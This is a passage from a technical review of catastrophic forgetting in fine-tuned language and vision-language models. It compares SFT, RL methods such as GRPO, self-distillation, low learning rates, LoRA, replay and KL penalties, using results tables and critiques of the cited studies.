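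Lai and colleagues give a different explanation. They calculate that the disturbance an RL update causes to earlier tasks should be about that of an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4. But GRPO cancels this factor by dividing each reward by the standard deviation within its group of answers, and it was still one of the two methods that forgot least.

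In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty by removing it from GRPO. They trained text-only Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. The trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed much the same without the penalty, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval.

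For the VLM, removing the penalty lowered GRPO's average on the seven tasks only from 60.0 to 59.5, but training became unstable on the last three, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The POPE score also fell to 74.2 when the model reasoned before answering, though it was 87.6 when the model answered directly. The penalty kept training stable and may have protected some behaviour outside the seven tasks, but it wasn't what preserved performance on them.

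### Answers go stale

Training on familiar answers does not always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested a method they call Self-SFT, which samples answers from the base model once, keeps the correct ones and runs ordinary SFT on them. They found that it can cause as much forgetting as SFT on answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the average drop, in points, on the tasks each model was not trained on.

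| Text-only model and training | After IFEval | After MMLU | After Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT helped on IFEval but was slightly worse than SFT on MMLU. These small models were trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is very high. At a tenth of that rate, Self-SFT forgot less but scored lower on the new task than it did at the higher rate, even with ten epochs instead of two.

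Sampling new answers at the start of every epoch worked much better. This method, Iterative-SFT, matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on IFEval and MMLU with little or no forgetting in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A likely reason is that a fixed set of answers stops being on-policy as soon as the model changes. Further training on it keeps raising the probability of those answers and lowering that of others that are just as good. New samples follow the model's current distribution, so training doesn't keep favoring the same few answers.

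In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that on-policy RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. This fits the VLM results in *RL Forgets!*.

### When the model cannot find the answer

RL needs some successful answers to reward. If a model is right 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, at least one is right in only 7.7% of groups. When all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Before training on each task, Lai and colleagues sampled a few answers to every question. No sampled answer earned a reward for 19% of the questions in ScienceQA, 58% in PathVQA and 63% in Geometry3K. This may partly explain why GRPO learned so much less than SFT on PathVQA.

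The jigsaw models did learn despite starting with a score of zero, probably because the reward gave partial credit for each tile in the right place. A random order has a 1 in 362,880 chance of being right, so rewarding only complete solutions would have given the models almost nothing to learn from. Partial credit may not be possible for a question such as which disease a slide shows.

Even when RL works, it is slow. GRPO took 710 GPU-hours to train the 3B jigsaw model and 2,200 for the 7B model, compared with 2 to 12 for the SFT runs. SFT on the GRPO model's answers takes few GPU-hours itself, but producing those answers takes many more. Stopping GRPO after one epoch would save about four fifths of that compute.

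Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) tries to avoid both problems by using worked examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one text-only model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the question and an expert's answer, while the student gets only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each position. Training therefore uses the student's own text and needs no reward. The model doesn't have to solve the question unaided, as long as it can use the expert's answer.

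The method depends on the teacher being accurate and close to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% when shown the expert's answer. The teacher's distribution was 0.68 nats from the base model's, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. They report that SDFT learned new tasks better than SFT, forgot substantially less, and learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

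Chavan and colleagues got worse results with SDFT when they used it as a baseline for Subspace Tuning. Text-only Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning, lost roughly 15 to 25 points of prior ability across their four domains. That loss is severe, though much smaller than the 43 points it lost on average with SFT. When they used SDFT to train the model on finance and then science, its finance score fell 20 points in the second stage.

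They also found an odd side effect in Olmo-3-7B-Think, another text-only reasoning model. After SDFT on medical answers, it sometimes referred to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. The teacher's prompt does include one, so the student had probably learned to write as if its own did too.

The SDFT paper came out before these tests, but its conditions for a good teacher suggest a possible defence. In three of the four domains, the expert answers included long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A teacher shown such an answer may imitate its style and move far from the base model. Chavan and colleagues say that SDFT helps with models that don't reason at length. They also describe it as training a model on its own rewrites of the data, whereas in the original method the student answers without seeing the data's solutions. If their runs followed that description,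 they tested a less on-policy method than the original.

Part of the problem may be that SDFT pulls the student all the way to the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice", meaning it favours learning over retention as far as the method allows, and proposes a target between the student and the teacher. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that self-distillation and SFT learn a single task about equally well. If so, SDFT's main advantage would have to be in retention, where the results for Qwen3-8B were disappointing.

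## Fourth view: a low learning rate and mixed data are enough

The fourth view holds that much of the reported forgetting comes from too high a learning rate, which makes each training step move the weights too far. Many of the comparisons behind the other three views test a new method against SFT at a single, fairly high learning rate. Lai and colleagues, for example, used a rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO. If the fourth view is right, a developer can train every weight of the decoder on ordinary answers, without a KL penalty, and cause very little forgetting. Li and colleagues make the strongest case for this in VLMs, though it depends on the training questions being varied.

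### Familiar and new images, familiar and new questions

Li and colleagues built their new task from ImageNet. Each question pairs a photograph with four possible names for what it contains, and the model answers with a single letter. The wrong names are hard to reject because the researchers used CLIP to find labels that resemble the picture. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one pass through the data, about 80,000 steps of 16 examples each.

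They then tested the model on every combination of familiar and new images with familiar and new questions.

| | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions ("What is this?") | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Flowers102, Caltech101, Stanford Cars |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA | MMMU, VMCBench |

ImageWikiQA consists of questions about facts related to the object in an ImageNet photograph, such as the habitat of a species. VMCBench is a multiple-choice test for VLMs. The usual comparison of MMMU scores before and after fine-tuning covers only the bottom right cell, so it can miss damage that appears only when the user asks something new about the kind of picture the model trained on.

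### The same accuracy at a tenth of the learning rate

The base model scored 80.1% on the new task. The last two columns of the table give the change from the base model, in points.

| Trained part | Method and learning rate | New task | Familiar images, new questions (as printed) | New images, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 91.56% | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Decoder | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 91.37% | +1.06 | −1.51 |
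| Decoder | LoRA, 10⁻⁴ | 91.08% | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 91.08% | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 90.96% | −1.36 | +0.49 |
| Projector | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 89.68% | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Projector | Full, 10⁻⁶ | 86.86% | +0.26 | +0.05 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the fully fine-tuned decoder's accuracy on new questions about new images fell from 61.8% to 28.2%, not far above guessing. At 10⁻⁶, it fell only to 60.3%, while accuracy on the new task was just 0.2 points lower than at 10⁻⁵. LoRA did no better than full fine-tuning at the lower rate. A researcher who had tried only 10⁻⁵ would have concluded that full fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting and that LoRA prevents it.

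The optimiser may be part of the reason. Adam rescales its updates, so a high learning rate can keep moving the weights in large steps even after the model has learned most of the task and the gradients have become small.

The low rate also worked on two other VLMs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 83.2% to 92.7% on the new task, with no loss on new questions about new images. LLaVA-1.5-7B started lower on the new task and rose from 65.5% to 91.4%, but its score on new questions about new images fell from 41.5% to 37.7%. The drop is larger after correcting for guessing. If every question had four options, the share answered correctly without guessing would have fallen from about 22% to 17%.

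Photographs of everyday objects are easy for a VLM, so Li and colleagues also trained the 3B model on microscope images of white blood cells and on frames from videos of pituitary surgery. Both tasks had six answer options. Accuracy rose from 18.2%, about chance, to 84.3% on the cells, and from 25.6% to 51.3% on identifying surgical instruments. Accuracy on new questions about new images fell by only 0.6 points after the cell training and 0.3 points after the surgery training, compared with 2.3 points after ImageNet training of the same length.

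So training on the unusual images caused less forgetting than training on the ordinary ones. The gradient account would explain this, since a stained cell has little in common with the pictures in MMMU. Unusual images are therefore a good test of whether a low learning rate can teach a model something new, but perhaps an easy test of whether it prevents forgetting. The surgery run also used the low rate and reached only 51%, so a higher rate might have taught the model more.

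### When only the question is new

The low learning rate did not protect the model on new questions about familiar images. Li and colleagues report in their text that accuracy on ImageWikiQA fell from 53.35% to 42.95% at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The table instead shows a gain of 1.06 points with the same settings, in a cell that covers only ImageWikiQA.

A mislabelled column would explain the conflict. Another table in the paper gives accuracy on *familiar* questions about *new* images as 86.80% before training and 87.87% after. That gain of 1.07 points matches the printed figure up to rounding. The paper's later experiments also build on the fall of 10.4 points, so that figure is very probably right. If so, the other entries in the column, including LoRA's small gain, probably belong to the wrong cell too. Li and colleagues write that LoRA also loses accuracy on ImageWikiQA.

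To find out why, they replaced one wrong option in each ImageWikiQA question with the name of the object in the picture. A question about where a bird lives might then offer three places and the name of the bird. Anyone who reads the question can rule out the name, but a model that has learned to name the object in each picture will tend to choose it.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ordinary options | Object's name among the wrong options |
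|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.25% | 42.05% |
| After fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ | 42.95% | 5.55% |

The planted name lowered the base model's score by 11 points and the tuned model's by 37. Li and colleagues call this task-specific overfitting, meaning that the model has learned to pick the object's name regardless of the question in the prompt. Zhai and colleagues saw the same behavior in their fine-tuned LLaVA models.

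The model must have retained the knowledge needed for many of these questions, because it answered them correctly until the name appeared among the options. But the experiment doesn't explain the original fall from 53% to 43%, when no name was among the options. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer fell from about 38% to 24%. The model may have been picking whichever option was closest to a name, or it may have lost some facts. Li and colleagues attribute the whole loss to overfitting, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

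### Mixing in general data

Their remedy is to stop the model from seeing only one kind of question. This is a form of replay, which means mixing examples of earlier or general tasks into the new training data. Li and colleagues kept the low rate and the 80,000 steps, and drew half of the examples from another dataset. They compared three:

- Flowers102, which asks the same kind of question about flowers, helped only marginally on ImageWikiQA.
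- OCR-VQA, which asks about text in images, helped more.
- LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions and answers, helped most.

The added images didn't need to resemble ImageNet, so the benefit seems to come from variety in the questions. This agrees with the *SEFE* result on varied answer styles. If always naming an object raises the loss on half of the training data, the model has to adapt its answer to the question.

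Li and colleagues then varied LLaVA-665K's share of the training data from 3% to 70%. At 50%, ImageWikiQA accuracy improved markedly, and accuracy on the new task was within about a point of training on ImageNet alone. Raising the share to 70% brought no further gain. The 50% run used 640,000 general examples, though they describe the method as adding a small amount of general data. A developer with a small dataset would need far fewer for the same ratio, but each one would still take up training time.

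A low learning rate needed very little replay when the model learned several tasks in a row. In *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, an earlier version of the paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues fully trained LLaVA-1.5-7B at a rate of 10⁻⁶ on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance in turn. Accuracy on remote sensing was 77.1% just after the model learned it and 79.1% after all five tasks. The final average was 66.9% with no replay and 67.2% when each stage included 20 saved examples from every earlier task.

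Ordinary LoRA without replay ended the sequence at 28.5%, and its remote sensing score fell from 80.7% to 26.8%. These figures come from the benchmark's creators, whose settings may have been poor for retention, so they don't show that LoRA is worse in general. They do show a drawback of the low learning rate, since LoRA initially learned remote sensing 3.7 points better than low-rate training did.

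### Longer answers in text-only models

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested low learning rates on text-only models, with answers much longer than a single letter. (They are not the Lin and colleagues who trained robot controllers.) Their main task, MedCalc, asks for a medical score or value calculated from a patient's notes, and the training answers include the full reasoning. They trained for up to 20 epochs and chose the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of following instructions, school mathematics and writing code.

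The paper compares plain SFT with several remedies. L2 regularisation penalises the squared distance between the tuned and original weights. Wise-FT averages the tuned weights with the original ones. TALR, the paper's own method, gives less weight to training tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows results averaged over Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

| Text-only method | MedCalc, 10⁻⁶ | General, 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
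|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Wise-FT | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Lowering the learning rate raised plain SFT's general score by 31 points and reduced its MedCalc score by 2.4 points. None of the remedies matched this at the higher rate. TALR came closest to preserving both scores, but its general score was 19 points lower than that of plain SFT at the lower rate, and its MedCalc score was less than one point higher.

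Gemma still seems to have lost several points of general ability at the low rate, since it scored 67.3 after plain SFT and 76.4 when Wise-FT averaged its fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The lower rate also reduced learning in some cases. Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6 on MedCalc at the higher rate but only 49.5 at the lower one. No single rate is safe in every case. When Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and a tenth of that rate held back learning.

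They also derive a limit on forgetting that helps to explain these results. For a given improvement Δ on the new task, the rise in loss on general text is at most about

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²ε

where ε is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the limit never reaches zero. This is only an upper bound under simplifying assumptions, and actual forgetting could be much lower. A related result puts the largest safe step in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlikely tokens in a training answer. An answer with four times as many unlikely tokens would need steps half as large.

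TALR follows from the same analysis. It multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the model's current probability for that token, with a minimum weight of 0.01. With τ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps 1%. As the model learns, unlikely tokens become more likely and their weights rise. The code sets τ from the typical loss in each batch. With τ fixed at 1 instead, Qwen3-4B never got above 21.7% on MedCalc at the higher learning rate, compared with 58.3% when τ was set from the batch loss.

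At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 more points of general ability than plain SFT but scored 1.7 points lower on MedCalc, while L2 regularisation kept only 1.5 more points of general ability than plain SFT. At the lower rate, TALR kept 2.5 more points of general ability than plain SFT and scored 3.3 points lower on MedCalc, so there was little reason to use it.

The comparison with LoRA is less useful, because LoRA ran at the same learning rates as full fine-tuning and barely learned the task. Li and colleagues trained LoRA at 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the lower rate here. Gemma's general score with LoRA is also exactly 12.41 at both rates, far below its scores with the other methods, which looks more like a faulty run or a formatting failure than gradual forgetting.

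Lin and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to SFT and found almost no benefit at any of three learning rates. But their penalty, with a weight of 0.001, was too weak to be a fair test. They estimated the divergence from a single token at each position, using the formula p/q − 1 − ln(p/q), where p and q are the base and tuned models' probabilities for that token. If the code applied this to the training answers, as the description suggests, then once a token was more likely than in the base model, the penalty offset at most 0.1% of the push to raise its probability further.

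### How far a low rate goes

The VLM experiments probably understate the forgetting that would occur in many real uses, because they train models on single-letter answers and measure prior abilities with multiple-choice tests. When Lin and colleagues trained models to sort shopping results into four categories, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was about as safe as 10⁻⁶ when the training answers were only labels, but less safe when they included reasoning. The higher rate also lowered scores less on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU than on mathematics and code. A VLM that still picks the right letter on MMMU may therefore have become worse at writing long explanations.

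Training on short answers can still cause heavy forgetting. Li and colleagues' run at 10⁻⁵ lost 34 points with single-letter answers, and the jigsaw models that trained on bare answers lost even more on some tests. The single pass through ImageNet was also long. It took 80,000 steps, about six times as many as 20 epochs of MedCalc.

Where the answers are long, a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but seems not to prevent it entirely. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results for a text-only model trained for competition mathematics. The model's instruction-following score was 73.9 before training, 54.4 after SFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 68.9 after SFT at a quarter of that rate. The lower rate removed about three quarters of the loss, and mathematics scores were almost the same at both rates. The paper's proposed method, which clips updates, kept the instruction-following score at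 71.3 and did just as well in mathematics. However, that run also used a smaller batch, so the clipping may not account for the whole difference, and an even lower rate might have prevented the remaining loss.

There is also some evidence from VLMs on long answers. In *Replay-free Sequential Fine-tuning of Medical VLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fully trained the decoder and projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B on pathology, surgery, blood cells and radiology in turn, without replay. The first three tasks were multiple-choice, and the last required free-text captions. Pathology accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.2% after the next two tasks, then to 54.5% after captioning. Captioning therefore lowered it more than twice as much as the other two tasks together. But the blood-cell score fell by only 1.8 points and the surgery score rose slightly, so captioning didn't harm everything the model had learned.

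Large losses of ability are still common in fine-tuned models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares text-only models before and after SFT and finds that general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. In one test that combined mathematics with formatting instructions, SFT raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the format. The 33.2-point average doesn't show how much of the loss a lower learning rate would have prevented. In *Model-Dowser*'s low-learning-rate run on one VLM, LLaVA, prior abilities still fell by 8.5 points.

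The microscopy and surgery results also don't show that a low rate is enough for every distant domain. The images in those tasks were new to the model, but the answers were still letters. Robot commands and the box coordinates in *SEFE* are outputs that the base model rarely or never produced, and it may need larger changes to learn them.

Whether a low learning rate can replace LoRA seems to depend on the model. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared full fine-tuning and LoRA at a range of learning rates on GPT-2, a small text-only model, using the same optimiser as in the model's original training. Full fine-tuning generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, and for any LoRA run there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less. Considering only the rate that was best for learning reproduced the familiar result that LoRA learns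 less and forgets less.

CLIP behaved differently in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026). After full fine-tuning on satellite images, it kept 55.0% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy at the lowest of four learning rates and 3.7% at the highest. With LoRA, at the setting that worked best on the satellite images, it kept 86.4% and scored only two points lower on those images than the best fully fine-tuned model. Lowering the learning rate greatly reduced forgetting, but full fine-tuning still forgot more than LoRA. CLIP doesn't generate text, so this result may not apply to a VLM's decoder.

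## Does divergence from the base model cause forgetting or only accompany it?

A KL penalty makes most sense if forgetting happens because the model's outputs move away from the base model's. If harsh training causes both the divergence and the forgetting, a penalty could reduce the divergence without reducing the forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., September 2025) provides the main evidence for a link. It proposes an "empirical forgetting law", which holds that forward KL from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much prior ability a model loses. If the law holds, a developer could use this measurement to track forgetting during training without any data from earlier tasks.

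It is also a little surprising, because changing how a model names birds doesn't by itself make it worse at reading charts. Something must connect the model's outputs on the new task to its outputs elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

### The ParityMNIST experiment

Training language models hundreds of times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from a very small network. The experiment goes as follows:

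1. Build a plain network with 785 inputs, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and ten outputs. The inputs are the 784 pixels of an image and one number that marks the task, +1 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and −1 for pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST).
2. Train it on 500 images of each kind together. For clothing, the label is the type of garment. For digits, any digit of the same parity counts as correct, so an image of a 4 may get the label 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, picked at random.
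3. Fine-tune on the digits alone in five ways: GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit 1, SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5, and SFT on a special "oracle" labelling.
4. Repeat each method with 15 learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two epochs, saving checkpoints along the way.
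5. For each checkpoint, measure the loss of accuracy on clothing and the forward KL from the original network on digits. Then fit a quadratic curve to the results.

The paper doesn't specify the optimiser, the batch size or the length of the first training stage, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose them.

RL and SFT fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two arbitrary SFT labellings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their points also lay on this curve. The fit for text-only language models was weaker (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to measurement noise and point out that the errors average zero. But this is true of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, so it doesn't show that the errors are noise.

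The toy result is also based on fewer independent runs than it seems to be. The sweep has 60 settings per method and about 500 data points, so each run contributes roughly eight checkpoints. KL and forgetting both tend to grow during training, which could produce a strong correlation even if neither affected the other.

### Rival predictors

Other quantities also grow during training, though, and they predicted forgetting less well in the same toy experiment.

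| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Squared (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |

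The Fisher-weighted measure counts a change to a weight more heavily if the old task's outputs are sensitive to that weight. The researchers also considered how many weights changed, since other work had found that RL changes fewer of them than SFT. In their runs, this difference came from rounding, because the number format they used, bfloat16, was too coarse to register many of RL's small updates. With a finer format, the difference disappeared and performance stayed the same.

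These results favour the first view over the second, at least for predicting forgetting. How far the outputs had moved predicted forgetting much better than how far the weights had moved. The small gap between forward and reverse KL is not a strong reason to prefer one direction in a penalty.

### Changing the labels on purpose

The oracle labelling comes closest to a causal test because it changes the divergence deliberately. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the distribution q that minimises KL(base || q) while putting all its probability on digits of the right parity. As written, this divergence is infinite for every such q, because the base model always gives digits of the wrong parity some probability. If those digits are left out of the sum, the solution is the base model's probabilities for the correct digits, rescaled to sum to one, which is also the solution for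 reverse KL.

If the base model had learned its random labels perfectly, it would give each of the five correct digits a probability of 0.2. A fine-tuned model that always answered 0 for even digits would then be 1.61 nats away from the base model in reverse KL, and one that split its answers evenly between 0 and 4 would be 0.92 nats away. The oracle labels would require no change.

SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than RL and gave the best trade-off of any method. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks. SFT therefore doesn't have to forget more than RL, and the choice among equally correct labels can greatly affect how much it forgets.

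These results do not show that divergence on the new task causes forgetting, because the labels change other things too. In the heron example, where both "herons" and "birds" are correct, the average gradient on the scores has a length of 1.07 if the label is always "birds" and 0.13 with oracle labels. Oracle labels therefore push the shared weights much less, which should reduce the change in outputs on every input, old or new.

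The variety of labels changes as well. Digits and clothing share the same ten outputs. Training a network to answer only 0 or 1 for digits steadily lowers the probability of the other eight outputs, which it still needs for clothing. The oracle labels keep all ten in use. A VLM has the same problem because its tasks share a single vocabulary. In the toy experiment, the shared outputs could explain much of the result without any special role for KL.

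An analysis of individual training steps gives the law some more support. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the direction of each update with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing. Updates that caused a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in that direction. Because the comparison ignores the length of each update, step size alone doesn't explain this pattern, but it is still a correlation.

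### Later tests on text-only models

*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker relationship. Chen and colleagues estimated forward KL on 100 examples of the new task for two small models, each trained on three tasks with three methods. Across the 18 runs, KL and the average drop on other tasks had a correlation of 0.52, equivalent to an R² of only 0.27 for a straight-line fit. Each cell in the table gives the KL followed by the drop in points.

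| Text-only model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
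| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The law probably fits better than the figure of 0.52 suggests. KL values for Countdown are many times larger than those for the other two tasks, so pooling all three mixes different scales. Calculated separately for each task from the same table, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though with only six runs each.

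These values are high partly because GRPO has both low KL and little forgetting. In four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and SFT on the same model and task, the run with the larger KL forgot *less*. Forward KL on the new task separates mild training from severe training quite well, but in these runs it did not help rank the two severe methods, Self-SFT and SFT.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law on text-only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on synthetic news or biomedical documents with several variants of fine-tuning, including LoRA. It correlated KL per token on the training data with declines in instruction following and mathematics.

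| Text-only model | Training data | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The paper presents this as a challenge to the law, but it is weak evidence either way. Each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none is close to that. Training on the biomedical documents also caused less forgetting in general, so there was less forgetting to predict.

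A more basic limitation is that a run's single KL value on the new task cannot show which abilities suffered. After plain fine-tuning on the news documents, Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points in mathematics and 15 in instruction following, but gained a point on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. In the paper's experiments, the largest losses were in skills the models had acquired late, during post-training.

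Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found a different pattern with SDPO, a self-distillation method for text-only models. Logic scores fell from 81.6 to 74.5 after training on mathematics, and scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 62.9 to 58.7. Coding scores rose slightly. The largest losses were generally on tasks moderately distant from the training data. Tasks very close to it improved, as did most very distant ones.

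Their comparison with GRPO does support a role for drift. SDPO changed the weights and responses more than GRPO did. After training on four subjects in turn, the SDPO model scored 9.9% on tool use, against 48.9% for the base model, while the GRPO model stayed above the base model in every category. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so the source of the answers can't explain that difference. The amount of drift might, although the two methods also differ in what they reward.

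### What the VLM evidence adds

There still seems to be no direct replication on VLMs. The closest evidence comes from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, which trained Qwen3-VL models with RL on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The paper compares GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the current task, but it doesn't correlate KL with forgetting across runs. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks.

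| VLM and training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO with penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO with penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |

The paper's figures don't really support its conclusion that the penalty fails to mitigate forgetting and only hinders learning. The drop was about 40% smaller with the penalty in both models, and the 4B model learned almost as much as without it. The conclusion fits the 2B model better, since the penalty reduced its learning by seven points and left it with lower final accuracy. Two comparisons are too few to settle whether the penalty works.

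Its theoretical argument is stronger. It proves that forgetting on an old task is limited by forward KL measured on *that task's* inputs. For a test scored from 0 to 1, the average score can change by at most

√(Hk/2)

where H is the maximum answer length in tokens and k is the average KL per token, measured along answers from the earlier model. With 200 tokens and k = 0.0001 nats, the score can change by at most 10 points out of 100. With k = 0.01, the limit is 100 points, which says nothing. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound with reverse KL, also measured on the held-out prompts.

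So a very small divergence on old inputs guarantees that little has been forgotten, but a large one doesn't prove forgetting, since the model may just phrase its correct answers differently. Neither theorem covers divergence on the new task. *RL Forgets!* argues that divergence on the new task can stand in for divergence on old tasks only when the old and new tasks are similar. A guarantee does require that similarity, but the toy network followed the law well even though digits and clothing look quite different. Shared weights and shared outputs may be enough to make the two divergences rise together.

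The same VLM study measured divergence on old tasks for two RL methods, GSPO (a relative of GRPO) and the paper's own CPO, which adds a penalty for changing the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. On the 4B model, both methods learned the tasks about equally well, but average accuracy then fell by 14.1 points with GSPO and by 2.4 with CPO. CPO also kept divergence on the old tasks much lower. This would be expected if drift on old inputs is the more direct cause of forgetting, though the study compares only two methods.

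Researchers are also looking for causes inside the network. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines whether RL preserves the circuits that a task relies on better than SFT does. It also measures output drift on the tasks the model should retain, so the two explanations can be compared on the same inputs.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

Even if the law held perfectly, a KL penalty might not prevent forgetting. The law describes models that diverged little from the base model because their training let them solve the task with small changes. A penalty instead limits divergence when fitting the labels may require large changes.

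We return to the heron photograph, for which "herons" and "birds" are both correct and "three" is wrong. An annotator has labelled every such picture "birds". The table compares a solution that stays close to the base model with the results of training on the annotator's labels. The penalised rows use the forward-KL optimum derived earlier.

| Model | "herons" | "birds" | "three" | Correct | Forward KL |
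|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 90% | 0 |
| Nearby solution | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.14 |
| Labels, no penalty | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% | 2.89 |
| Labels, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.33 |
| Labels, λ = 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 93% | 0.15 |

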